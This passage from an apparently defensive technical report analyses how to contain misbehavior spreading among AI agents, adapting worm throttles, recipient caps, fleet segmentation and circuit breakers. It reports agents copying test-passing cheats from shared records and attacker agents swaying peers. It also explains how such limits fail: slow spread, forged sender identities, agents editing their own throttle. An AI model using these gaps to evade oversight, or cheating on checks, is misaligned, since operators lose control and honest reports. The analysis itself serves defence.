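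They then released Nimda on a closed network of 16 computers and varied how many of them had the throttle, repeating each test 10 times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes on average. With throttles on 4 or 8 machines, it took slightly less time, a difference that is probably due to chance. With throttles on 12, it reached only about half the machines in the same period and still had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on all 16, it did not spread.

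Partial coverage did so little because the throttle limits only the traffic a machine sends and doesn't protect it from incoming attacks. When half the machines had throttles, the other eight could still attack every machine at full speed. Partial coverage did reduce the worm's traffic, by about a quarter with 4 machines throttled and by more than half with 8. An operator who looked only at message volume would therefore think the throttle was working while the worm was still reaching every machine.

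There is less evidence on how the throttle affects legitimate traffic. Several researchers ran it on their own computers and reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also replayed recorded traffic from an 80-port switch at Hewlett-Packard through a simulated throttle. They found that most connections passed without delay and that the throttle flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm, but they called these results preliminary. Ganesh and colleagues warn that such limits can cause problems for busy servers and for file-sharing programs, which normally contact many new machines.

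### Throttling instant messages

The closest precedent for agents is the instant-messaging version of the throttle, which Williamson developed with a colleague, Parry. Instant-messaging worms sent files or links to everyone on an infected user's contact list. Mannan and van Oorschot (2005), in *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures*, point out that this list gives a worm targets that are online and run the same software. Messages to them rarely fail, so detectors that look for failed connections miss the worm. An agent in a fleet has much the same advantages, because its directory lists other agents that often run the same model.

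The messaging throttle runs on the server that relays all messages, the equivalent of an agent fleet's gateway. It also keeps a list of recent contacts. In the version its designers preferred, the server sends a message to a new contact immediately and adds an entry for it to a queue, from which it removes entries at regular intervals. If too many entries build up, the server blocks messages to new contacts and asks the user to confirm that the recorded messages are legitimate. Users see no delay in normal use, but a few harmful messages always get out before the block.

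Williamson and Parry used data from Hewlett-Packard to choose the settings. The data covered the contact lists of 710 employees and 39,740 messages from 223 senders over 72 days. When the list held five recent contacts, less than 10 percent of most users' messages went into the queue. One new contact a minute seemed comfortable for users, but Williamson and Parry recommended a limit 1,440 times stricter, one a day, to restrict a worm effectively.

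The throttle has its strongest effect on users with long contact lists, who could spread a worm furthest. Williamson explains in SC Media's *IM security* that people regularly chat with only a few of their contacts, and that this number hardly depends on how many contacts they have. A worm that picks names at random from a list of 100 will choose someone outside the five recent contacts 95 percent of the time, so it triggers the throttle sooner than on a list of 10, where it will do so half the time. Williamson says the throttle can't stop a worm but can slow it until other defenses are ready.

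It is unclear whether agents show the same pattern. A coding agent that works with two reviewers probably does, but an agent that hands out tasks may contact many colleagues in one minute and never write to them again. An operator would need to examine its own message logs before choosing settings, as Williamson and Parry did. Even a careful study can mislead if the logs come from a quiet period or an unusual group. The Hewlett-Packard senders averaged fewer than 2.5 messages a day, while Mannan and van Oorschot found an average of 334 per online user on Eyeball Chat, a public service.

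Mannan and van Oorschot also point out that a worm controlling the user's computer may be able to answer the confirmation question itself. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to ask the suspected agent whether its queued messages are legitimate. The question has to go to a person or a separate system that the agent can't influence.

Their own proposal is to throttle only file transfers and messages with links, because instant-messaging worms depended on these. Eyeball Chat users sent one file for every 181 text messages, so the limit would rarely affect them. It would work less well for agents, because they can pick up misbehavior from plain text, such as the written plans that Hu and colleagues tested.

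### One new recipient a minute

Suppose a gateway applies the original throttle to a fleet of agents. Each agent can message its five most recent recipients without delay and one new recipient a minute, and the throttle shuts it off when 20 messages are queued. An affected agent starts writing to 10 new agents a minute. Its queue grows by 9 messages a minute, so the throttle shuts the agent off after about 2.2 minutes, when it has reached about two new recipients. Without the throttle, it would have reached 22 by then and 600 within an hour.

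Suppose a coordinator has to brief 50 new helpers and writes to all of them at once, as it should. At most five messages pass immediately, the next 20 fill the queue, and the throttle shuts the coordinator off before it has contacted the rest. The only difference the throttle can detect between the two agents is that the honest one sends messages faster.

An operator could avoid this by putting the 50 helpers on the coordinator's list in advance, but if the coordinator becomes affected, it can then expose all 50 without delay. Approving the helpers for one briefing only might be safer, because later messages to them would count as new contacts again. The briefing itself would still be unprotected, and it is probably the message that helpers are most inclined to follow.

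The throttle also becomes less effective as an affected agent slows down. The table applies the shutdown formula to the same settings, assuming the agent's list is already full and it makes no other new contacts.

| New recipients tried per minute | Time until shutdown | New recipients reached by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 20 |
| 1.5 | 40 minutes | 40 |
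| 1 | never | 60 every hour |

An agent that contacts one new recipient a minute never builds up a queue. It may work this slowly without trying to evade the throttle, because it may take several minutes to finish a piece of work before passing on the result. If the agent stays affected for two hours at one new recipient a minute, and one exposure in ten leads to adoption, it reaches 120 agents and affects 12 of them, so R is 12. To bring R below 1 with a rate limit alone, the operator would have to allow fewer than five new recipients an hour.

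### Spread that needs no new recipients

The throttle doesn't delay messages to recent recipients, so it doesn't slow misbehavior that spreads among regular partners. Small teams may never trigger it. In the workspace that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, which six coding agents shared, a list of five recent recipients would have held all of an agent's colleagues, and no message would have been delayed. The relay attack on Microsoft's internal platform also stayed within a group of six.

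Mannan and van Oorschot describe how a worm could exploit this gap. It would wait on an infected computer for a few minutes or hours, note whom the user writes to, and then spread to those contacts first. Even a list of five may be too generous in a large network. They cite a simulation by the security company Symantec in which an instant-messaging worm infected 500,000 machines in about 30 seconds, although each user had only three unique contacts. An agent wouldn't need to wait, because its conversation history shows which colleagues it usually writes to.

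Regular contacts matter more when adoption rates are high. In the example with 10 attempts a minute, the affected agent exposes two new recipients and up to five regular ones before the shutdown. If all seven are exposed once, R is 0.7 when one exposure in ten leads to adoption and 6.3 when nine in ten do. Most of these adoptions occur among regular partners, whom the throttle doesn't protect. Limiting messages between regular partners would help, but it would also slow the exchanges that most teamwork depends on.

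Rate limits can also miss the reach of posts with many readers. The messaging throttle did not account for group chats, where one message reaches many people. Shared records are even harder to limit this way, because an agent that saves a file doesn't contact anyone. In most of Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through such a record, so a limit on direct messages would not have affected it.

A gateway could close part of this gap by counting readers instead of posts. Each time a new agent opened an entry, the gateway would count one new recipient against the author's allowance. Once the allowance ran out, no more new readers could open the entry until the author gained more. The gateway would have to control reading as well as writing, and remember who wrote each entry. It would also delay an honest warning as much as a cheat, unless the operator let warnings through by a separate route.

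### Caps on the total number of recipients

Slow spread is a problem for any control that looks for unusually high activity. Ganesh and colleagues simulated this with the company traffic described earlier. Each simulated computer had a detector that added up evidence from failed connections and cut the machine off once the evidence was strong enough. They tuned the detector for about one false alarm per machine per year and assumed that a quarter of a worm's attempts found a vulnerable machine. They ran the simulation 40 times for each worm speed.

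| Attempts per second | Outbreaks over within 30 minutes | Average infected machines in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | all, before any further machine was infected | – |
| 1 | 85% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 34 |

The slowest worm, which made one attempt every 100 seconds, spread by far the furthest. At that speed, the detector took so long to gather enough evidence that each infected machine could infect several others first.

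A cap on the total number of recipients also limits worms that spread slowly, which can evade a rate limit. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) analyzes a limit of M different addresses per machine over a long period, such as a month. Each machine's counter goes up by one when the machine contacts an address for the first time in that period. If the counter reaches M, the operator takes the machine off the network and checks it thoroughly before returning it with its counter at zero. At the end of the period, the operator also checks the remaining machines before resetting their counters.

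In Sellke and colleagues' mathematical model, a worm picks addresses at random, and each attempt finds a vulnerable machine with probability p. If a cap stops each infected machine after M attempts, that machine infects M × p others on average, which is the worm's R. They prove that the outbreak is certain to die out if M is no larger than 1/p, and may continue if M is larger. This condition doesn't depend on the worm's speed, because a fast worm that reaches the cap within minutes gets no more attempts than a slow one that takes weeks.

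For worms, this limit is very high. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours in 2001, had about 360,000 vulnerable targets among 4.3 billion possible addresses. So p was about 1 in 11,930, and any cap up to 11,930 addresses would have ended the outbreak. If 10 machines are infected at the start, the model gives a 99 percent chance that the total stays below 360 with a cap of 10,000, and a 95 percent chance that it never exceeds 27 with a cap of 5,000. A thousand simulated outbreaks with the cap of 10,000 closely matched the model.

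The cap of 5,000 addresses would have stopped Code Red without interfering with normal use. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of these computers, 97 percent contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

The method works because a worm wastes nearly all its attempts on addresses with nothing vulnerable, whereas an affected agent wastes few because it writes to colleagues that read its messages. If each new recipient gets one exposure, the adoption rate replaces p, and the largest safe cap is 1 divided by the adoption rate. The next table also shows the stricter cap that keeps R at or below 0.5, which limits the average outbreak to two agents, including the seed.

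| Chance that a new recipient becomes affected | Largest cap that ends every outbreak | Largest cap with an average outbreak of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11,930 (Code Red) | 11,930 | 5,965 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 34% | 2 | 1 |
| 94% | 1 | none |

Vaid measured the last two rates for rejected and accepted cheats in a shared record. At 94 percent adoption, even a cap of one new colleague leaves R at 0.94, and each seed leads to an average of about 17 affected agents before the outbreak ends. A cap that lets a coordinator reach 50 helpers is safe only if the adoption rate is below 2 percent. Lifetime caps are therefore most practical where training, warnings or sound grading have already made adoption rare.

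The limit has to be tighter when an agent can message the same recipient repeatedly. A worm usually gains nothing by attacking the same machine twice, but an agent that resists one message may give in to a later one. If each message has an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one of ten messages to the same agent will succeed 65 percent of the time. The safe cap then falls from 10 recipients to one. The cap therefore has to count messages as well as recipients, like the budget per sender that Niu and colleagues analyzed.

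The cap also fails if an affected agent can restart with a new count. Sellke and colleagues avoid this by checking every machine before resetting its count. For agents, the check would have to include memory files and unfinished work. Agents that create helpers need a further rule, since each helper would otherwise have its own limit. The simplest rule is to count a helper's contacts toward the limit of the agent that created it.

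### Where to enforce the limit

Operators can enforce a limit at the sender, at a gateway that serves a group, or at a central point that all traffic crosses. Twycross and Williamson put their throttle in each computer's operating system. The throttle also works on a gateway because it keeps a separate list and queue for each source address.

Jamil and Chen note in *Effectiveness of Rate Control in Slowing Down Worm Epidemics* that a computer can monitor its own activity best, but that a worm that takes over the computer may disable the throttle. Installing the throttle on every machine is also difficult without central management. The same concerns apply to agents. A limit inside the software that runs a coding agent is easy to add, but an agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to change it, even by accident. It is safer to enforce the limit at a gateway that the agent cannot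 modify.

How many agents a limit covers matters as much as where it is placed. If agents mix freely and a limit completely stops a fraction f of them from causing exposures, R falls to (1 − f) × R. An outbreak with an R of 4 therefore still has an R of 2 when the limit covers half the fleet, and the operator has to cover more than three quarters to stop it. A central point is attractive because one limit there can cover every agent.

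Wong and colleagues used mathematical models and simulations to compare the three locations for limiting worms. According to Jamil and Chen, they found that limits on individual computers or local network routers slow a worm only in proportion to how many have them. They concluded that limits on backbone routers, which carry traffic between many networks, are the most effective. Jamil and Chen object that the analysis assumed every path runs through one central hub, unlike on the internet. This objection matters less for a fleet whose messages all pass through one service, but it applies fully if the agents also share files, caches and default networks, since these provide paths around that service.

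Jamil and Chen used a different mathematical model, with 120,000 vulnerable machines in 10 equal networks and a worm as fast as Slammer. Each network's router could limit outgoing traffic or traffic in both directions, but it did not affect spread within the network. Limits in both directions worked much better than outgoing limits alone, and the advantage grew as more networks were covered. With only outgoing limits, machines in unprotected networks kept infecting those in protected ones, as also happened in the Nimda tests. In the model, incoming limits helped even though they took effect only after an unchecked worm would have reached a quarter of all machines.

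This suggests that a gateway for agents should also limit how many new senders can message each agent in an hour. The limit would protect agents behind the gateway from those the operator doesn't control, such as customers' agents or an older fleet without a throttle. But it would not suit an agent that handles requests from the public, because that agent gets messages from new senders all the time.

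*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) presents methods that let inexpensive network hardware stop a scanning machine after fewer than 10 attempts, with very few false alarms. A worm that guesses addresses usually reaches nobody in 10 attempts, but an affected agent can reach 10 colleagues with 10 messages. If 10 percent of them adopt the behavior, that is already enough for an R of 1.

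A rate limit's accuracy also depends on how it identifies suspicious contacts. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several methods on real traffic and recorded attacks from a large network. Methods based on the Domain Name System, which translates names into numerical addresses, made substantially fewer errors than methods based on other traffic statistics. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, while a worm that guesses numerical addresses doesn't need to.

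An operator could look for a similar sign that a contact between agents has a legitimate reason. A message could pass freely if the task plan names the recipient or the recipient wrote first, and all other new contacts would go into the queue. The coordinator could then brief its 50 helpers without delay if the plan listed them. The plan would have to come from a source the agent can't edit, and the method would still miss misbehavior that spreads through planned contacts.

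### Limits in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of software controls, includes ready-made limits for agents. *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for the toolkit's public preview, describes token buckets whose size depends on how much the operator trusts the agent. The toolkit sorts agents into four privilege levels, called rings.

| Ring | Requests per second | Largest burst |
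|---|---|---|
| 0: core infrastructure | 100 | 200 |
| 1: highly trusted agents | 50 | 100 |
| 2: most agents | 20 | 40 |
| 3: new or untrusted agents | 5 | 10 |

A second limiter handles requests between services. In the tutorial's example, each agent can make 10 requests a second with bursts of 20, and all agents together can make 100 a second with bursts of 200. If a request would exceed either the agent's limit or the shared one, the limiter refuses it and returns a wait time. The agent then has to resend the request itself, whereas the virus throttle would hold it in a queue. By default, the limiter also sends a warning once an agent has used more than 80 percent of its allowance.

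These limits work better against runaway loops and service overload than against spreading misbehavior. If each message counts as one request, an agent in ring 2 can send a burst of 40 messages and then 20 a second, which lets it reach 100 colleagues in 3 seconds. Even an untrusted agent in ring 3 needs only 18 seconds. The buckets count requests regardless of recipient, so 100 messages to one partner use up as much of the limit as one message to each of 100 strangers.

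The toolkit also includes a detector for unusual behavior. It divides an agent's rate of calls by an expected rate and multiplies the result if the agent calls functions above its own ring. At a score of 10, it blocks the agent until an operator resets it. In the tutorial's complete example, the expected rate is 10 calls a second, averaged over a minute, and the detector counts only calls that the rate limiter has approved. An agent in ring 2 can average at most about 21 calls a second, so its score for calls within its own ring never gets much above 2. A high rate of these calls therefore can't trigger the detector unless the operator lowers the expected rate.

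After an agent has had more than 10 requests refused, the example calls a kill switch, which ends the agent, records the reason and reverses any unfinished steps. This works somewhat like the throttle's shutdown at 100 queued connections, but it is stricter, because a well-behaved agent that retries too quickly during a busy moment can lose its work within seconds.

Operators can adapt the toolkit for containment because they can change the limits for each ring and set how many tokens each request uses. They could lower the refill rate to one token a minute and deduct a token only for messages to new recipients, but they would have to add the list of recent recipients themselves. They could also deduct a token for each expected reader of a post. The limiter refuses any request that needs more tokens than the bucket contains, so the bucket would have to hold at least 50 tokens to allow a post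 with 50 readers. The same agent could use those tokens to send 50 direct messages instead.

All of these limits depend on knowing which agent sent a request. The limiter for web requests reads the sender's identity from a label on the request and treats all unlabeled requests as coming from one anonymous agent. If agents can write this label themselves, an affected agent could invent new names and get a full bucket for each, so the gateway has to verify the identity before it counts the message against an agent's limit. An agent also gets a full bucket when it moves to another ring, which lets it send a new burst of messages just as its privileges change.

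## Dividing a fleet into groups that cannot freely reach one another

A rate limit slows an affected agent, but the agent can still reach the whole fleet eventually. Segmentation restricts which agents an affected agent can reach. Agents talk freely within their own group, but only a few kinds of checked messages may pass between groups.

### How operators build the groups

The starting point is a table of which types of agents may communicate. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance for financial firms from an open-source software foundation, recommends that operators define and enforce one. For a fleet that develops software, it might look like this:

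| Sender | To research agents | To coding agents | To review agents | To release agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Free | Findings form | No | No |
| Coding | Question form | Free | Code and test results | No |
| Review | No | Verdict form | Free | Approval form |
| Release | No | No | Status code | Free |

Misbehavior among the coding agents can then reach the release agents only through a review agent. A gateway enforces the table. It verifies the sender's identity, looks up the two groups, checks that the message contains only the permitted fields, and then delivers or refuses it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends running such format checks outside the agent, where an affected agent can't easily switch them off.

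Fixed formats work best for short reports, because a status field with four allowed values can't carry a cheat the way a free-text comment can. Format checks do little to stop cheats in the code sent to reviewers, because the cheat may be part of the code itself, as it was in Vaid's experiments.

Agents can also exchange material through anything they share, without sending messages. FINOS therefore recommends that each type of agent have its own credentials, database, cache, temporary files and, where possible, endpoints (the addresses at which agents reach a tool). The MITRE ATLAS entry on segmenting agent components recommends setting boundaries around tools and data sources with containers, restricted network access and limits on tool calls. It also recommends building each container from a clean image before every run, which removes files that an affected agent left behind. Where groups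 must share a tool, another ATLAS entry recommends that the tool take on the permissions of the agent calling it. This prevents a coding agent from using a shared search tool to read the release group's files.

Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory and privileges this way may be more durable than filtering text alone. But these are recommendations, and neither FINOS nor MITRE ATLAS reports how much they slow the spread of misbehavior.

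Divisions can also have gaps, such as a shared service that the operator overlooked, so FINOS advises testing them regularly. Wu and colleagues distinguish between whether information can cross a division and whether an agent that receives it acts on it. Tests should check both, and checking the first can reveal an open path before any agent has found it.

### When an outbreak crosses between groups

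Suppose an operator divides 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50. In the worst case, one affected agent spreads the behavior to its whole group. If each affected agent has a 1 percent chance of carrying the behavior to another group, a fully affected group starts 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 new group outbreaks on average. This is the reproduction number for groups rather than agents, and because it is below 1, the spread ends after reaching about two groups on average, including the first.

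If the chance is 3 percent, a fully affected group starts an average of 1.5 new outbreaks, so the misbehavior can keep spreading. In the standard epidemic model, it still dies out early by luck about four times in ten. Otherwise it typically reaches more than half of the groups.

Rate limits inside the groups also help protect the rest of the fleet. If they hold R within a group to 1.6, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 32 of the 50 agents. At a 3 percent chance of crossing, those 32 agents start an average of 0.96 new outbreaks, just below the threshold of 1, compared with 1.5 if all 50 were affected.

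Segmentation protects far fewer agents when misbehavior starts in several groups at once. The next table gives the average number of affected agents in this model, again assuming that misbehavior reaches every agent in an affected group.

| Chance that an affected agent carries the behavior to another group | One seed | 10 seeds in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 1% | about 94 | about 640 |
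| 3% | often more than half the fleet | about 860 |

In an undivided fleet, the same outbreak could affect all 1,000 agents. With a 1 percent chance of crossing between groups, dividing the fleet saves about 900 agents if the outbreak starts from a single seed, but only 360 if it starts from 10. Even with perfect separation, 10 seeds would affect half the fleet, because each starts in a different group.

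A common cause, such as a broken task that the operator gives to every group, can easily produce seeds in many groups at once. Assigning each task to only one group would keep those seeds together, so that 10 seeds would affect 50 agents instead of 500. This assignment would not help against a flaw in the model that all the groups share.

### How large a group should be

The number of outbreaks that one affected group starts is the group's size multiplied by the chance of crossing. To keep that number below 1, a group must have fewer than 100 agents at a 1 percent chance and no more than 33 at 3 percent. Smaller groups also lose fewer agents to each seed. The averages below are for a fleet with many groups, so the figure for groups of 50 is slightly higher than in the table above.

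| Agents per group | New group outbreaks at 1% | Affected agents per seed at 1% | New group outbreaks at 3% | Affected agents per seed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | no limit | 3 | no limit |
| 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | no limit |
| 25 | 0.25 | 33 | 0.75 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.3 | 14 |

The table overstates the benefit of very small groups because it uses the same chance of crossing for every group size. If each agent works with 20 colleagues, a group of 10 can include at most nine of them, so at least 11 are in other groups. More messages then have to cross between groups, and the chance of crossing rises. A better approach is to use message logs to find which agents work together, then choose the smallest groups that keep most of their contacts inside.

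As with the seed rate, a small test can't measure the chance of crossing. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 runs with no crossings.

### Which links to cut

Some links, both within and between groups, contribute much more to spread than others. The usual measure of a network's connectedness, also used in Niu and colleagues' model, is the largest eigenvalue of its link matrix, a table with a row and a column for every agent and a 1 wherever two agents have a link. If every agent starts with a score of 1, and each score is repeatedly replaced with the sum of the neighbors' scores, the scores in most networks soon grow by the same factor each time. That factor is the largest eigenvalue. If all links and agents are alike, R is the factor multiplied by the chance that an affected agent affects a given neighbor.

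In a ring of 50 agents, each agent has two neighbors, so the scores double each time and the eigenvalue is 2. Adding a coordinator linked to all 50 raises the eigenvalue to 8.1, although the average number of links per agent stays below four. If an affected agent has a 20 percent chance of affecting each neighbor, R rises from 0.4 to 1.6. However, the eigenvalue can overstate the effect of a single hub. If the coordinator can take up the behavior only once, it causes one jump of about 10 affected agents rather than lasting growth.

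Operators can also use the final scores to estimate how much cutting a link would lower the eigenvalue, because the drop is roughly proportional to the product of the scores at the link's two ends. In this example, cutting one of the coordinator's links lowers the eigenvalue about six times as much as cutting a link in the ring. Operators should therefore look first at links between highly connected agents.

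Cutting a link between groups can greatly limit how far an outbreak spreads, even if it barely lowers the eigenvalue. Suppose two groups of 50 agents, in which everyone can reach everyone else, are joined by a single link. Cutting it lowers the eigenvalue only from 49.02 to 49, but reduces the number of agents an outbreak can reach from 100 to 50. To find such links, an operator can apply the same measure to a table of groups, where each entry is the expected number of outbreaks that one affected group starts in another.

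In the example with a 3 percent chance of crossing, each group starts 1.5 outbreaks spread evenly over 19 others, or 0.079 in each. If the operator lets each group communicate with only 12 others, the total falls to 0.95 and the spread ends. This works only if agents don't redirect the blocked messages to the remaining groups. If they do, the total stays at 1.5, as R did under the fixed sender budget that Niu and colleagues analyzed.

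When each agent needs a certain number of other agents to check its work, spreading the links evenly is safest. Niu and colleagues prove in their mathematical model that, among networks where every agent has at least k links, R is lowest when every agent has exactly k, provided such a network exists. A few agents with many links raise R even if all the others have only the minimum.

### Experiments on network shape

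Most of the experiments with agents use six or fewer, so they are better evidence about which agents to link than about large divided fleets. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of six GPT-4o-mini agents was an attacker that argued for wrong answers. The other five answered, read their neighbors' answers and answered again, for 10 turns in total. The table shows the accuracy of the five normal agents on two of the tasks. The study's centrality scores imply the attacker's position, and therefore its number of links.

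| Network | Attacker's links | Facts, first turn | Facts, last turn | Math, last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Ring | 2 | 93.9% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Tree | 2 | 93.9% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Star | 5 | 95.0% | 66.8% | 84.8% |
| All connected to all | 5 | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that densely connected networks are more vulnerable, but the attacker's position probably explains much of the difference. The attacker was at the end of the chain and at the hub of the star. Across the five networks, final accuracy on facts was lower when the attacker was more central, with a rank correlation of −0.90. On math problems, the correlation was only 0.10.

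The fully connected network also did much better than the star, although the attacker could reach all five normal agents in both. This is probably because each normal agent received messages from four honest agents in the full network but apparently only two in this star, whose outer agents also formed a ring. Cutting links between honest agents can therefore make an attacker more persuasive. The fully connected network lost its advantage when there were many attackers, and its accuracy on math fell from 89 percent with no attackers to 44 percent with five.

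The network's shape made almost no difference when agents hardly ever adopted the behavior. For example, when the attacker defended social stereotypes, the normal agents in all five networks still recognized almost every biased statement. Adding more normal agents gave limited protection against false facts, and in some networks accuracy fell again once there were too many.

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of links more gradually. They connected six GPT-3.5 agents to one another and removed links at random until only a chain remained. On 500 questions that the group of agents had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and measured how often the group's final answer became wrong. The effect was up to 19 percent smaller in the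 chain than in the full network. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so it may understate the difference in how often errors reached the final answer.

Fewer links also weakened useful corrections. On 500 questions that the team of agents had answered wrongly, Shen and colleagues gave one agent the correct answer, and its effect on the final answer was 10.5 percent greater in the full network than in the chain. They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around those likely to make errors. An operator would have to know in advance which agents are accurate, and an accurate agent can later become affected.

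Larger networks have so far been studied only in simulation. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that chose between two words and did better when they matched their partner. Each agent followed response probabilities taken from one of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and remembered its last five interactions. Once all agents used the same word, the researchers replaced some with committed agents that always used the other word. They then measured how many committed agents it took to convert the whole population in at least half of the runs.

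In the network with the most uneven links, the median share of committed agents needed was 3 percent when they were hubs, 16 percent when the researchers placed them at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. Fewer hubs were needed because they took part in many more interactions. This supports protecting highly connected agents or removing their links first.

When each agent had only four links, the population took up to 12 times longer to agree on a word than when all agents could interact. For most of the models, however, fewer committed agents were then enough to overturn an established word, so the sparse network protected the population less well than its slower speed suggests. With Phi-4, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the word that the population preferred was 12.8 percent in the sparse network and 28.8 percent in the fully connected one. With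 Llama, the share was higher in the sparse network, at 30.7 percent compared with 23.7 percent.

This may be because an agent with four neighbors, one of them committed, hears from that one in a quarter of its interactions, whereas an agent in a large open population rarely meets the same agent twice. If so, a few persistent agents could take over small groups more easily, even though small groups contain the damage afterward. Choosing a word is much simpler than deciding whether to cheat, so these percentages do not carry over to a working fleet. But the results from Passaro and colleagues give operators a reason to test whether a few persistent agents can take over parts of a divided fleet, as well as how fast misbehavior spreads through it.

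### The coordinator that talks to every group

Most divided fleets still need a coordinator, an agent that hands out work to all the groups and collects the results. This agent can spread misbehavior from one group to the others. Suppose an affected coordinator would spread the behavior to all 20 groups. If each of the 50 agents in an affected group has a 1 percent chance of affecting the coordinator, an outbreak in one group has a 39 percent chance of reaching the whole fleet. To keep that risk below 5 percent, each agent's chance must be about 0.1 percent or less.

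The operator can't cut all of the coordinator's links, so it is better to make the coordinator less likely to adopt the misbehavior. In the example of the coordinator and the ring of 50, if the coordinator is a tenth as likely as the other agents to adopt the behavior, R falls from 1.6 to 0.7 without cutting any links. Fixed report formats, a model that rarely copies misbehavior and an early warning in the coordinator's instructions could all help. The coordinator must also not forward free text between groups, because doing so can expose agents to a cheat even if the coordinator hasn't adopted it.

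Another option is to use a separate coordinator for each group and let an ordinary program combine their reports. If one agent has to coordinate all the groups, the operator can start a fresh conversation for each, since the running conversation was the main way cheating carried over between tasks in Vaid's experiments. This would remove much of the risk, as long as the coordinator's memory files don't carry misbehavior between groups.

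Restricting what each group sees can also hide harmful work. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* by giving harmful requests to single agents and to teams. The experiment concerns misuse by a user, not misbehavior spreading between agents. The table shows how often the agents completed the harmful task.

| Setup | Browser tasks | Coding tasks |
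|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% |
| Four specialists who communicate directly | 7% | 20.6% |

In the browser tasks, the coordinator split each request into small steps, such as opening a page or filling in a field, and the specialists carried out steps that looked harmless by themselves. Agents that communicated directly saw the full goal and refused more often. In the coding tasks, the chain was the riskiest design, so Hagag and colleagues conclude that no network shape is always safest. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks, whether it worked alone or with a coordinator.

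In a divided fleet, the forms passed between groups should therefore state the purpose of the work as well as the next step. The operator can fill in the purpose from the original task description, so that an affected coordinator can't disguise what the other groups are helping to do.

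## Circuit breakers on shared tools and shared records

Even when agents are divided into separate groups, several groups often need the same search service, package store or results record, and misbehavior can spread between them through these shared resources. A circuit breaker can automatically cut off access to such a resource. Engineers designed circuit breakers for tools that stop working, so operators have to change what trips the breaker, what it stops and how access resumes before it can contain misbehavior.

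### Closed, open and half-open

Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, describes the software version of the switch that protects a building's wiring, and credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing it. All calls to a tool go through the breaker, which has three states:

- Closed: calls reach the tool, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: the breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the tool.
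- Half-open: after a waiting time, the breaker lets a trial call through to test whether the tool works again.

In Fowler's simplest version, the breaker opens after five failures in a row, and any success resets the count to zero. Fowler also suggests opening it at a certain failure rate, such as 50 percent, or setting a separate threshold for each type of error, such as 10 for time-outs and 3 for failed connections. The breaker in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a set interval, so occasional failures don't open it. It closes again after several trial calls succeed in a row, but reopens if one fails.

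Suppose a fleet makes two calls a second to a shared code search tool. The breaker opens after five failures within 30 seconds, waits 30 seconds, and closes after three successful trial calls. The tool's database fails at 10:00:00 and recovers at 10:00:50.

| Time | Event | State of the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The first call fails | Closed |
| 10:00:02 | The fifth call fails | Open |
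| 10:00:32 | A trial call fails | Half-open, then open again |
| 10:00:50 | The database recovers, but the breaker still refuses calls | Open |
| 10:01:02 | A trial call succeeds | Half-open |
| 10:01:03 | The third trial call succeeds | Closed |

Only six calls reached the broken tool, instead of about 100. But in the last 12 seconds, the breaker refused about 24 calls that would have worked. A shorter wait would reduce that number but send more trial calls to the tool while it is still broken.

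### When the harmful call succeeds

A breaker that counts errors can't detect a successful cheat, because every part of the system appears to work.

Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, found the same blind spot when they studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write and repair software. One agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so a breaker that counts errors could not have stopped it, and the loop ended only when a person shut down the run. The platform's breaker now also trips when an agent stops making progress, for example after four identical tool calls. This rule catches stuck agents but can miss an agent that copies a cheat, because that agent seems to be making progress.

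Operators therefore need signals that relate to the misbehavior itself:

- Call volume can reveal a sudden outbreak, but it misses agents that spread misbehavior at a normal working pace.
- Near-identical writes from many agents may show copying. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* lists repeated identical intents among the warning signs of a spreading failure. Honest agents can also produce matching work, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. Cheats can also differ in wording, so the comparison should cover what code does, such as treating one test input differently from all others.
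- Unusual destinations include a folder or network address that the agent's task doesn't require. To use this signal, the operator needs a list of the destinations that each task does require.
- Reviewer rejections are a strong signal when the reviewer is as accurate as the one in Vaid's experiment, which caught nearly every cheat.

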